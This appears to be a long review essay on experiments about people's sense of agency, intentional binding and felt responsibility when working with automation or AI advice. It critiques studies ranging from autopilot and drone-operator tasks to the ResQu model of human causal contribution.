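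The other study, *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments* (Spaccasassi, Cenka and colleagues, 2023), tested 70 people online, most of them students. They clicked a mouse, heard a sound up to 900 ms later, estimated the delay, and said whether their click or the computer had caused the sound. In control trials, the button on the screen went down by itself. Participants then watched 36 short clips in which one person harmed another deliberately, harmed them by accident or did no harm, and rated each act from 1 to 9 for malice, moral permissibility and whether it deserved punishment.

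People who underestimated the delay more after their own clicks judged accidental harm to be less permissible (a correlation of 0.32). People who more readily said they had caused the sound also judged accidental harm to be less permissible (0.27) and saw more malice in it (0.33). There were no significant correlations for deliberate harm.

The result for delays is weaker than it looks. Spaccasassi and colleagues also calculated binding against the control trials, and this corrected score did not correlate significantly with any moral judgement. The correlation of 0.32 comes from the uncorrected errors, so it may only show that people who underestimate short intervals in general are slightly stricter about accidents. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which reach significance more easily. Spaccasassi and colleagues compared three measures of agency with four ratings of three kinds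 of clip. None of their findings would remain significant after a standard Bonferroni correction across all 36 combinations, although they say the findings did remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants judged what strangers had done and did not rate how responsible they felt for outcomes of their own, so even a solid correlation would not be about felt responsibility. The link to felt responsibility comes from the wording of the abstract, which describes a strong sense of agency as "stronger feelings of responsibility over our own actions". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly describes a person who doesn't notice their own agency as someone who "fails to feel responsible for the outcome".

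### When another person could have acted

Better evidence about causes comes from experiments that add a second person. In *Beyond self-serving bias*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2016) found that people felt less agency over an outcome when someone else could have acted in their place, even though it was always obvious who had caused it. In *Losing Control in Social Situations*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 20 people in a brain scanner. Participants pressed a button to stop a balloon from bursting. They lost up to 30 points if they stopped it and at least 80 if it burst. In half of the trials, they believed that another player might stop it first and spare them the loss. After each trial, they answered "How much control did you feel over the outcome?" on a scale from 1 to 8.

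The analysis covered only trials in which participants stopped the balloon themselves. They rated their control 0.54 points lower when the other player could have acted (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.95). Since the trials came in random order, this is good evidence that another potential actor lowers felt control. It doesn't show whether participants felt less responsible, because the question was about control. Beyer and colleagues nevertheless call the difference between the two sets of control ratings a "diffusion of responsibility score". This label makes a difference in felt control look like a measurement of felt responsibility, though it is understandable, since diffusion of responsibility is the usual name for people's tendency to hold back when others could act.

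El Zein and colleagues made the opposite substitution, asking people how responsible they felt but reporting a decreased sense of agency in their title. Ratings were 0.76 standard deviations lower when participants chose with one partner than when they chose alone. They fell by another 0.24 in a group of five, and by a further 0.96 when someone else chose for them. But participants' real influence fell as well, because the partner's choice might count instead of theirs, or the group might outvote them. The ratings may simply be accurate reports of how much participants contributed, which would fit the paper's definition of responsibility as a judgement about the causal connection between a decision and its outcome. The experiment shows that sharing a decision lowers responsibility ratings, but it doesn't show that a weaker experience of control is the reason.

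### Asking people who work with AI

The same substitution occurs in research on artificial partners. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) asked participants how much control they felt over the outcome, on a slider from "No Control" to "Full Control". They interpret such ratings as the conscious attribution of responsibility. An officer like Tom, who reports little control but a strong duty, would score low on this slider however responsible he felt.

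In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone operators who decided whether to attack. In some trials, an AI recommendation appeared after participants had reviewed the scenario and before they decided. After seeing the outcome, participants rated how responsible they felt for their decision, from −100 ("not at all responsible") to 100 ("fully responsible"). Ratings averaged 69.11 with AI advice and 75.22 without it. They were also slightly lower when participants had 4 seconds to decide instead of 15.

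On an ordinary scale from 0 to 100, the averages would be about 85 with advice and 88 without. Participants felt highly responsible either way, and the advice made a small difference. They were rating responsibility for their decision, though, and a drone operator can feel fully responsible for a decision but much less responsible for the deaths that follow. They also gave the ratings after the outcome, and the published analysis does not separate good outcomes from bad ones. The comparison is still reasonable evidence that advice lowers responsibility ratings. But because participants did not rate their control, it can't show whether they felt less in control, thought they had contributed less, or expected the AI to take some of the blame.

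## Experiments in which control, binding and responsibility diverge

The benefits office could automate the officer's job in stages. At first the officer reads a file, decides, fills in the form and signs. Next the classifier supplies the decision, and the officer fills in the form and signs. Then the software fills in the form too, and the officer only signs. Finally, the system stops payments without needing a signature. If the sense of agency is a single quantity, binding and ratings of control should both fall at every stage. An early experiment with an autopilot found this pattern, but most later experiments with artificial partners and AI advice did not.

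### The autopilot experiment

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. The aircraft needed a new heading whenever another aircraft blocked its route. At the lowest of four levels of automation, participants chose the heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. The autopilot chose the heading at the second level, also entered it at the third, and also engaged it at the fourth. A message about whether the manoeuvre had worked appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms later, and participants estimated this delay. After every nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

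With each step up in automation, participants judged the interval to be longer and gave lower ratings. Both effects were large, with a partial eta squared (the share of variation an effect explains after setting aside the other effects in the analysis) of 0.69 for the intervals and 0.79 for the ratings. The correlation between a person's judged intervals and their ratings averaged −0.84. Berberian and colleagues concluded that binding is an implicit measure of agency and hoped to use it to test whether pilots feel in control.

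The correlation is limited evidence because it is based on four points per person and both measures changed steadily with automation. Anything else that changed steadily with automation would correlate about as well with either measure. For example, people who have just chosen and entered a heading have done more work and probably watch more closely for the message. Effort or attention could therefore explain the whole effect, but movement alone can't, because participants pressed the same button at three of the four levels.

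The ratings also covered causing the manoeuvre, and the autopilot contributed more to it at each successive level of automation. Likewise, an officer who gives a lower rating once the software fills in the form is right. Finally, automation had no significant effect on judged intervals at 750 ms, the delay closest to those in most binding studies. The experiment is good evidence that automation can change both measures, but weak evidence that they measure the same thing.

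### A partner that might step in

The two measures moved in opposite directions in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, by Le, Burke and Bayliss. Participants pressed the space bar to stop a growing circle before it turned red. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if the circle turned red. In some blocks they worked alone, and in others with "Bobby", a virtual partner shown as a smiling emoji. Bobby was a script that stopped the circle on at most 30% of trials, and only after it had passed 80% of its maximum size. In baseline blocks the circle stopped by itself.

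A tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour 600 to 1,000 ms later. Participants reproduced this delay by holding down the space bar, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The comparison between working alone and working with Bobby used only trials in which the participant stopped the circle.

In the first experiment, the 123 people analyzed reproduced 98% of the true delay when alone and 91% with Bobby. For an 800 ms delay, that is about 56 ms more binding with Bobby. The effect was small, with a Cohen's d (the difference in standard deviations) of 0.24. Control ratings fell from 69 alone to 63 with Bobby (d = 0.28). A second experiment with 102 people and slightly longer delays gave similar results. Participants reproduced 89% of the delay alone and 84% with Bobby (d = 0.28), and their control ratings fell from 72 to 62 (d = 0.58).

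The fall in control is much better established than the rise in binding. Across both experiments, the Bayes factor was above 1,000 for the fall and 3 for the rise, which barely meets the usual threshold for evidence.

The second experiment also included blocks in which Bobby watched but could not act. Control ratings then averaged 70, close to the solo figure and clearly above the 62 when Bobby could step in, so Bobby's presence alone did not lower the ratings. The same comparison for binding was inconclusive at best. Participants reproduced 87% of the delay while Bobby watched and 84% when Bobby could act, and the difference was not significant. Le and colleagues suggest that the rise in binding also depends on the partner being able to act, but their data don't establish this.

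Another problem with the comparison is that Bobby acted only when the circle was already large, so it took over some of the trials in which participants had waited longest. The analysis of the joint blocks left those trials out, while the analysis of the solo blocks kept similarly long waits. The remaining presses in the joint blocks therefore probably came earlier on average, and participants lost more points when they pressed early. They saw how many points they had lost before they estimated the delay or rated their control, and people tend to claim less control over bad outcomes. A reanalysis that matched trials by the size of the circle would show how much this matters.

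### Cadets with AI advice

Two other drone experiments by the group at the Royal Military Academy measured binding as well as felt responsibility. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets saw a radar grid with allies and, on two thirds of trials, one enemy. If the cadets left an enemy alone, it would kill five allies. An attack would kill the enemy but could also kill allies nearby. For example, with 20 allies nearby and a 30% chance of hitting them, an attack would kill six allies on average, one more than holding fire. The control trials had either no enemy or no ally at risk.

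The cadets completed three blocks with increasing assistance. In the first, the display only marked the area around the enemy. The second added a scale showing the risk to allies, and the third replaced the scale with a yes-or-no recommendation based on the expected losses. The cadets confirmed each decision with a second key press, heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 ms later, and estimated the delay. After each block, they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100.

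The ratings averaged 84 with the basic display, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. Assistance explained a substantial share of the variation (partial eta squared 0.36), though the drop from 72 to 59 was not significant by itself. Binding did not change detectably with assistance (partial eta squared 0.02), but it was weaker after morally difficult decisions. Cadets underestimated the delay by 119 ms after those decisions, compared with about 146 ms after the others, and a smaller underestimate means weaker binding.

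Salatino and colleagues had expected the opposite of this last result, based on earlier work on moral outcomes, and the same group later found the opposite in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). Cadets again played drone operators, this time with no AI, an aggressive AI or a conservative AI. The AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials. Binding was stronger in those trials than in the others, and cadets felt less responsible when they worked with either AI.

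In the later experiment, binding was higher on difficult trials than on easy ones, and responsibility was lower with AI than without it. Because these are separate comparisons, they do not show that the AI raised binding while lowering responsibility. Suppose the benefits officer's binding is 60 ms for hard files and 40 ms for routine ones, whether or not the classifier's mark is on the screen. The officer's responsibility rating is 80 without the mark and 65 with it. These figures would produce the same two results, even though the mark has no effect on binding.

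In both experiments, AI advice lowered responsibility ratings, but the results differed on how moral difficulty affects binding. That effect might be unstable because difficulty could influence binding in at least two opposing ways. The difficult trials in the 2023 experiment took cadets 4.6 seconds on average, against 2.3 and 2.8 seconds for the control trials, which may reflect greater mental load. Le and colleagues cite evidence that mental load weakens binding. However, a decision with lives at stake might strengthen binding by drawing attention to the outcome. Small changes in the task could determine which influence is stronger.

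### Telling a computer what to do

The officer might give instructions to an AI system instead of receiving advice from one. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied a simple version of this in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. The manuscript is dated October 2026, but the data are probably several years old, because the first of its two online experiments ran under COVID-19 restrictions and the analysis used software from 2022.

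In the first experiment, with 35 people in the analysis, a key press produced a beep, then a synthetic voice named a direction, and finally a square moved that way. In the second, more game-like experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, participants pressed a key, the voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost moved in that direction to win or lose ten points. In some blocks they chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. They estimated either the delay from their key press to the voice or the delay from the voice to the movement.

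Participants judged the first delay to be shorter, relative to its true length, than the second. Choosing the direction had no detectable effect on either estimate. But when participants rated the extent to which they had caused the ghost to move, they mostly gave high ratings if they had chosen the direction and low ratings if the computer had. Pressing the space bar caused the ghost to move just as pressing an arrow key did, so participants seem to have taken the question to be about who decided where it went. An officer who answers "I didn't really cause it" after signing a marked file may likewise mean that they didn't make the decision.

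Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome. Their statistics don't support the claim about the outcome. They fitted a line that predicted each error from the length of the delay, then tested whether the residuals, the part of each error the line didn't predict, were below zero. Residuals from such a fit average about zero across all the estimates, so if those for the first delay are below zero, those for the second are almost certain to be above it. In the second experiment, the residuals averaged −42 ms for the first delay and +31 ms for the second. Didion and colleagues mention that the raw errors in the first experiment showed a similar pattern, but their published tests against zero use the residuals. The second delay also began with a voice instead of the participant's own movement, which could lengthen the estimates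 regardless of what people felt about the outcome.

They recommend that designers encourage people to reflect on what they have asked a computer to do. That may be good advice, but the experiment varied choice, not reflection. It more directly implies that officers will probably give higher ratings if they specify what the system should do than if they only start it.

### A computer that pulls the hand

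*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) reports the largest gap between the two measures. The study tested 46 students at Hokkaido University in pairs. Each student held a motorised arm that moved a cursor to press one of two virtual buttons, and a tone followed 300, 500 or 700 ms later. Participants controlled the cursor alone, shared it with their human partner, or shared it with a program that picked a button at random and pulled the participant's hand towards it.

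At the end of the session, participants rated from −3 to 3 how much agency they had felt in each condition. The ratings averaged 2.6 alone, 0.2 with the human partner and −2.2 with the computer. Their estimates of the delay, however, did not differ significantly between conditions. Across the three delays, the 41 people in the binding analysis averaged 495 ms alone, 518 ms with the human and 488 ms with the computer. Participants could lose almost all sense of having pressed the button on purpose and still judge the delay much as they did when acting alone.

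When people shared control with another human, by contrast, the 22 who said they had pressed the button intentionally had stronger binding, relative to their own solo trials, than the 19 who said they had not (d = 0.82). Those 22 also tended to lead the movement. The two groups' binding did not differ significantly when they worked with the computer.

Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict what their hand is about to do. The computer pulled smoothly and regularly, so participants knew when the button would go down even though they weren't in charge. In a human pair, the leader knew better than the follower when the button would go down.

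However, the design left little room for binding to vary. Before every block after the first, participants completed three solo trials and learned the true delay each time. By then their solo estimates were nearly perfect, averaging 314, 489 and 682 ms for the three delays. This training may have removed most of the usual underestimation, leaving little binding for a controlling partner to reduce. The blocks also always came in the same order. The finding that binding did not change is therefore less certain than the collapse in ratings, which is clear.

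### Whether explanations restore control

*Aligning Minds and Machines*, a 2026 preprint, tested whether explaining what an AI is doing can restore felt control, using a simulated self-driving car. Participants felt less in control with AI assistance than when they controlled the car themselves, and explanations partly restored the feeling. The most effective explanations combined a "proximal" reason with a "distal" one, terms that psychologists usually use for the immediate action and the wider goal. Explanations helped less when participants had said what they wanted and the car did something else. This limit makes sense, because an officer who wanted to keep a payment going will hardly feel in control just because the software clearly explains why it stopped the payment.

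*The Transparency Paradox* reports the opposite effect for office decisions. Among 557 business students who received AI recommendations, those given detailed reasons reported slightly less autonomy than those given hardly any (3.73 against 3.84, d = −0.19). Students who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes intellectual curiosity, instead reported more autonomy when given detailed reasons.

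The two results don't directly contradict each other. In the car, the AI had taken over the driving, and an explanation could make its behaviour easier to follow. In the office task, the business students still made the decision, and a detailed argument for one option may have felt like pressure. Autonomy, the sense of deciding freely, also differs somewhat from control over an outcome. The benefits officer's situation is closer to the students', so a page of reasons under every "overpaid" mark could easily make the officer feel less free to disagree.

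### The results side by side

Each row of the table compares a condition in which the machine did more, or could do more, with one in which it did less. An empty cell means the study did not take that measurement. The table omits the office experiment because all of its participants received AI recommendations.

| Study | Comparison | Binding | Rating of control, causation or agency | Rating of responsibility |
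|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | More automation against less | Weaker | Lower | |
| Le and colleagues | Partner able to act against working alone | Slightly stronger | Lower | |
| Salatino and colleagues | Recommendation against basic display | No detectable change | | Lower |
| *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* | Either AI against no AI | Measured, but the reported rise compares trial types | | Lower |
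| Didion and colleagues | Computer choosing the direction against the participant choosing | No detectable change | Lower | |
| Woolford and Suzuki | Computer partner against working alone | No detectable change on average | Much lower | |
| *Aligning Minds and Machines* | AI-assisted driving against manual control | Measured, but the abstract gives no overall effect of AI | Lower | |

Ratings fell in every row, regardless of the task or wording. Binding fell in one row, rose slightly in another and did not detectably change in three. This gives managers another reason to ask officers about control instead of measuring binding.

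No study in the table includes questions about both control and responsibility, so none can show whether people felt less responsible because they felt less in control. The cadet studies include questions about responsibility but not control.

The table has no column for accountability because none of the studies measured it, and responsibility ratings are a poor substitute for measuring it. In the 2023 drone experiment, the cadets decided whether to attack and confirmed the decision themselves at every level of assistance. Their responsibility ratings were 25 points lower with the recommendation than with the basic display, although they had the same authority to fire and opportunity to refuse. The recommendation might still affect whether a mistaken attack was excusable.

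Most of these machines were also very simple. Bobby, the voice in the ghost game and the program that pulled the hand all followed short scripts, and the drone recommendation came from multiplying deaths by probabilities. None of them could discuss a file with the officer or argue for a decision.

### Three explanations for the divergence

Le and colleagues think that binding and ratings come from two parallel systems, one producing the feeling of agency and the other the judgement of agency. When a partner might act, the first system has more need to separate the person's actions from the partner's, which strengthens binding. The person can also leave the job to the partner, and earlier research suggests that having more options strengthens binding. But having to guess what the partner will do makes the decision harder, which lowers the conscious rating.

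The part about options explains more of the table than expected. Binding fell when the autopilot took choices away and rose when Bobby added one. The cadets could choose freely at every level of assistance, and their binding stayed the same. In the ghost game, choosing a direction had no effect on binding, but participants took the rewarded direction 99% of the time, so they hardly had an open choice. The results from Hokkaido fit worst. The program that pulled the hand took away nearly all of the participant's choice and should have weakened binding, unless the repeated training had already removed most of it.

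Without the part about options, the theory of two systems predicts very little, because it allows binding to rise, fall or stay the same while ratings fall.

Alternatively, binding may track something other than agency, which would make the divergence unsurprising. Woolford and Suzuki propose that it tracks predictability, which explains their own results well. They also use predictability to explain an earlier experiment by Grynszpan and colleagues, in which people who shared control with another person showed more binding than people who shared it with a robot. The robot sometimes led and sometimes gave way, so its movements may have been hard to predict. The results with Bobby are harder to explain this way, because a partner that might step in at any moment makes a trial less predictable, yet binding rose slightly. Even if what followed the participant's key press was as predictable as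 when they worked alone, binding should have stayed the same.

Attention could explain both the autopilot and the Bobby results. People might watch the screen less closely when an autopilot does the work and more closely when a partner could act first. But none of the studies measured attention, so this is a guess, and it is nearly as flexible as the two-system theory.

The remaining explanation is that, when giving ratings, people may divide control and responsibility among everyone who could have acted. They would then lower their own share when Bobby is available, even on trials in which Bobby does nothing, but not when Bobby can only watch. This fits research by Ciardo's group, cited by Le and colleagues, in which people reported less control when working with a robot than when working alone, but not when working with a mechanical pump. Perhaps they saw the robot as a partner and the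 pump as equipment. If so, calling the classifier a "digital colleague" could lower the officer's ratings without any change to the software.

Some evidence points the other way. Le and colleagues found no correlation between control ratings and people's general tendency to see machines as human-like. Beyer and colleagues propose that anticipating another person's actions makes one's own choice harder. This would also explain why ratings fell, and it would mean that people were reporting a real change in their experience. Some participants may also have rated the whole block instead of the single trial. In the first experiment, participants stopped the circle on 82% of solo trials but only 68% of trials with Bobby, so a slightly lower rating with Bobby would have been accurate.

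The explanation based on beliefs about sharing has no implications for binding, so it could be true together with either of the others. It is the most convincing explanation of the ratings, because they varied with what people knew about who could act or who had decided. None of the explanations fits all the binding results, and several of those results are too weak to need explaining.

### A design that would decide between them

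To separate the explanations, a researcher has to independently vary what people believe about sharing, how predictable the press is, and whether it is voluntary. Existing studies mostly change these together. The benefits officer's task could be adapted for this, using mock files so that no real claimant is at risk.

As in the study with and without the classifier's mark, the officer signs each file and estimates the delay before a confirmation appears. On a random half of the files, a backup program can stop the payment if the officer waits too long. The researcher sets the deadline late enough that the program almost never acts, and compares files that took the officer about the same time. This avoids the selection problem in the experiments with Bobby. After each estimate, the officer rates either their control or how far they would owe the claimant an explanation. Asking for only one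 rating per file makes it less likely that one will influence the other.

Varying when officers learn about the backup program tests whether beliefs about sharing explain the lower ratings. Officers learn whether the program is on either before they start reading a file or after they have signed and estimated the delay, just before they give the rating. Late news can't make the choice harder or change what signing felt like. If it lowers ratings as much as early news does, beliefs about sharing are enough to explain the fall. If only early news lowers them, the backup program probably changed officers' experience while they were deciding.

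Passive presses test the explanations of binding. On some trials, a small motor pushes the officer's finger onto the key. A countdown precedes half of the presses of each kind, and the officer times the voluntary ones to it. If the countdown increases binding for both kinds of press and the backup program makes no difference, binding depends on predictability. If early news of the backup program strengthens binding after voluntary presses but not after equally predictable passive ones, a separate system that responds to agency becomes much more plausible. A secondary task, such as spotting a faint dot near the confirmation, would show whether attention also changed.

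The study would have to be large. If the effect on binding is about a quarter of a standard deviation, as it was with Bobby, a simple within-participant comparison would need roughly 130 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing the effect between voluntary and passive presses would take considerably more people. The autopilot experiment had 13 participants and the 2023 drone experiment had 31, so an effect of this size could easily have gone undetected in either.

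## Calculating how much the person contributed

In the 2023 drone experiment, cadets felt less responsible when the software recommended a decision. They may have been right, since someone who mostly follows recommendations contributes less to the decisions. To check whether a person's sense of responsibility is accurate, a researcher has to calculate their contribution without asking them about it.

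Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a formula for how much a person contributed to a decision. They call the result "responsibility", but it is the person's causal share, meaning the part of the decision that nobody could predict from the AI system's output. They first applied the formula to autonomous weapons and found that the human share is often low even when people perform major functions.

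### Entropy and the formula

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, in bits. If the officer stops half of all payments, the decision is as uncertain as a coin toss to someone who knows nothing about the particular file, and its entropy is 1 bit. If the officer stops one payment in ten, guessing "continue" is correct nine times in ten, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The general formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each possible decision.

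Now suppose the person guessing can see the classifier's mark. The conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty that remains about the officer's decision X when one knows the system's output Y. The share is the fraction of the original uncertainty that remains:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

If the mark always predicts the decision, the share is 0. If the mark doesn't help at all, the share is 1, or 100%.

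Analysts can calculate the numerator from office records as H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of the decision and the mark. Several of Douer and Meyer's papers have H(X,Y) − H(X) instead. This appears to be a misprint, because the second formula gives the uncertainty about the mark for someone who knows the decision.

Suppose the classifier marks half of the files as overpaid, and the officer departs equally often from both marks. The officer then stops half of the payments, so H(X) is 1 bit. If the officer departs from the mark in 10% of files:

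H(X|Y) = −(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9) = 0.47 bits

The share is therefore 0.47 / 1, or 47%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Files in which the officer departs from the mark | Officer's share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |

The share reflects how hard it is to predict the officer's decisions from the mark, so a share of 47% does not mean that the officer decided 47% of the files. As the officer departs from the mark more often, the share rises quickly at first, because even occasional departures make every decision less certain. It falls again once the officer departs from the mark in more than 50% of files. An officer who always did the opposite of the mark would have a share of zero, because anyone who knew the mark could predict their decisions.

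The person's share also depends on which marks they overturn. An officer who overturns 20% of the "overpaid" marks and none of the "correct" ones also departs from the mark in 10% of files. Their share is only 37%, because their decision is completely predictable in the half of files marked "correct".

### Calculating a share from real records

The share rises steeply when the departure rate is near zero, so estimates from small samples are unreliable. An officer who departs from one of 100 marks has an estimated share of 8%, but their long-run departure rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, which corresponds to a share of almost zero to about 30%.

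Analysts also need to calculate the share separately for each officer. If one officer always follows the mark and another always does the opposite, each has a share of zero. But their combined records give a share of 100%, because someone who doesn't know which officer signed a file can't predict the decision from the mark.

Detailed outputs cause the reverse problem. If the system writes a different paragraph about every file, each output occurs only once, so every output appears in the records to predict the decision that followed perfectly. The officer's share comes out as zero regardless of what the officer did. The analyst can avoid this by grouping the outputs first, for example into recommendations to stop or to continue.

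The formula also assumes that the officer's habits and the mix of files stay stable. If an officer is still learning, or tires towards the end of the day, different periods need separate calculations.

### Students who overruled a better system

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model with 60 students who played quality inspectors. In each trial, the students saw a rectangle representing an item and decided whether to accept the item or reject it as defective. Defective items had taller rectangles on average, but the heights for defective and intact items overlapped. A small square turned red if a classification system classified the item as defective, and green if it classified the item as intact. Students earned 1 point for a correct decision, lost 1 point for rejecting an intact item, and lost 2 points for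 accepting a defective one.

The experiment varied the detection sensitivity, or d′, of both the students and the systems. d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average defective item and the average intact item as they appear to the person or system classifying them. At a d′ of 0, a person or system can only guess. The weaker system had a d′ of 1 and classified 69% of items correctly, while the stronger one had a d′ of 2.3 and classified 87% correctly. Douer and Meyer changed how much the rectangle heights overlapped to give half of the students a d′ of 1 and the other half a d′ of 2.3. Every student completed 100 trials with each system, the first 50 of them mainly for practice.

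For each pairing, Douer and Meyer calculated the share that an ideal participant would contribute, where an ideal participant combines the rectangle and the coloured square in the way that earns the most points. They then measured the students' actual shares from their choices. In three of the four pairings, the students' average share was within 13 percentage points of the ideal.

The weaker students with the accurate system were the exception. They should have contributed 12%, but they contributed 46%. According to the formula, a 12% share here means overruling the system in fewer than 2 trials out of 100, and a 46% share means about 10 out of 100. The extra contribution made their decisions worse. Their effective d′ was 2.0, below the 2.3 of the system alone, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the colour.

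These students had enough information to avoid this mistake. On a scale from 1 to 7, the weaker group rated their own ability at 4.5 on average, while students as a whole rated the accurate system's ability at 5.4. Douer and Meyer conclude that the weaker students still overestimated themselves. The students may also have wanted to do more than copy a colour, since Douer and Meyer suggest that people who feel they contribute little may interfere more than necessary.

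A second experiment, with 30 students who all had a d′ of 1, showed that the person's share depends on the system's threshold as well as its accuracy. Both systems had a d′ of 2.3, but one had a much lower threshold for giving a red signal. It missed almost no defects but flagged 65% of the intact items, so only about half of its red signals were correct. The ideal share rose from 12% with the ordinary threshold to 73% with the low one, and the measured share rose from 43% to 85%. If the benefits office sets its classifier to miss almost no overpayments, the officer will likewise have more mistakes to correct, even with no improvement in reading files.

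### How much students thought they had contributed

After working with each system, the students rated several statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Three of the statements were about their own contribution:

- They had used the system's indications to choose an action.
- They had relied more on those indications than on their own ability.
- The system had contributed little, and they could have done about as well without it.

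Douer and Meyer reversed the scores for the first two, so that a high score always meant a large human contribution, and averaged all three.

| Student and system | Ideal share | Measured share | Rating of own contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker student, weaker system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weaker student, accurate system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate student, weaker system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
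| Accurate student, accurate system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second experiment: ordinary threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second experiment: low threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The ratings largely rose and fell with the measured shares, and the correlation across the six group averages was 0.94. Douer and Meyer conclude that participants judged their contribution "quite accurately". The data support this for the differences between conditions but not for the level of the ratings, because they normalised both sets of figures before comparing them. If a rating of 1 meant 0% and a rating of 7 meant 100%, every rating would be between 12 and 32 percentage points below the measured share. But the students probably didn't use the scale that way. Someone who overrules the system in one trial out of ten might reasonably say they contributed about 10%, although the formula gives them almost 50%.

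Douer and Meyer also estimated how the experimental conditions influenced the ratings. The strongest effect came through the students' opinion of the system's ability, which mattered more than their measured share. This analysis is less convincing than the table, because the opinion and the rating came from the same questionnaire and may have had the same biases. If the analysis is right, officers who believe the classifier is excellent may think they contribute little even if they often overrule it.

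Douer and Meyer call these ratings "subjective responsibility", but none of the three statements mentions responsibility. They correspond to the question Dana and Tom answered about contribution, not the one about owing the claimant an explanation. The students also rated their agreement with a statement that "a human remains responsible" for the classification when aided by the system. The weaker students rated their own contribution with the accurate system at 2.5, but their agreement with this statement averaged 4.3. They may have thought that a person can contribute little to a decision and still have to answer for it.

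### A cheese factory and its tanks

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors short-circuits and indicates that a tank is empty when it still contains milk. Flushing that tank ruins the milk. The operator can avoid this by walking to the tank, climbing a ladder and looking inside, but this takes about 15 minutes.

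Alerts are correct 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty with 90% accuracy. Even if an operator believes that there is milk in the tank, the alert is still correct in 99.775% of cases. Checking a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750 shekels on average, and flushing one that contains milk costs 5,040. For an operator who suspects a false alert, the expected costs are:

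Checking: 0.99775 × 750 = 748 shekels

Flushing: 0.00225 × 5,040 = 11 shekels

An ideal operator therefore always flushes the tank. The alert completely predicts the decision, and the operator's share is zero.

Five people at the factory then judged an operator in three imagined incidents. In the first, the operator flushed a tank that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier, and 2,000 litres of milk were lost. The factory's control-room operator thought the imagined operator had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker held the imagined operator fully or almost fully responsible. The two managers and the supervisor were more lenient in the second incident, which involved a smaller loss and a more plausible alert. In the third, the operator checked a tank, found it empty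 and delayed production. The quality manager approved, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the delay.

Douer and colleagues suggest that managers may unfairly blame operators who rightly trusted an alert. That is a reasonable concern, although they describe the five people's answers as anecdotal. But the calculation leaves out the supervisor and managers' argument that the operator should have consulted the supervisor. It includes only two options, flushing the tank or climbing the ladder. It also treats the alert as an average one, but a tank usually lasts about four hours, so an alert half an hour after refilling should have aroused suspicion.

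### Watching someone else decide

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) tested the difference between operators and onlookers more systematically. In each of 30 pairs of students, one performed the rectangle task while the other sat behind and watched. All the students who performed the task had a d′ of 1. Their measured shares were 81% with the weaker system and 49% with the accurate one, close to those in the first experiment.

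Both students in each pair then rated how much the person doing the task had contributed. With the accurate system, those who did the task gave an average rating of 2.5, and those who watched gave 3.1. With the weaker system, the averages were 4.5 and 4.2, respectively. Observers therefore noticed less of the difference between the two systems, though they did not generally overestimate the person's contribution. A manager may similarly fail to notice how much an officer's contribution falls when the office installs a better classifier.

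This only partly supports the factory result. In the factory, colleagues judged responsibility for a costly mistake, while the student observers judged contribution over many trials in which little was at stake. Someone could agree with an officer about how much the officer contributed and still blame the officer more than the officer does.

### Calculations for a single decision

The average share is a poor guide to how much the person contributed to any particular file. In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through unauthorised trading, and an inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its risk system. The chief executive and two other senior managers resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) use the case to ask whether people should have to resign whenever they ignore a warning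 that turns out to be right, given how many warnings are false. They propose two measures of a person's responsibility for a single past decision.

The first measure compares three estimates of the probability that, for example, a claimant was overpaid. One uses only the system's output, another uses only what the person found out, and the third combines the two in the best possible way. The person's share of the information is larger when the combined estimate is closer to their own:

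Share = distance from system's estimate / (distance from system's estimate + distance from person's estimate)

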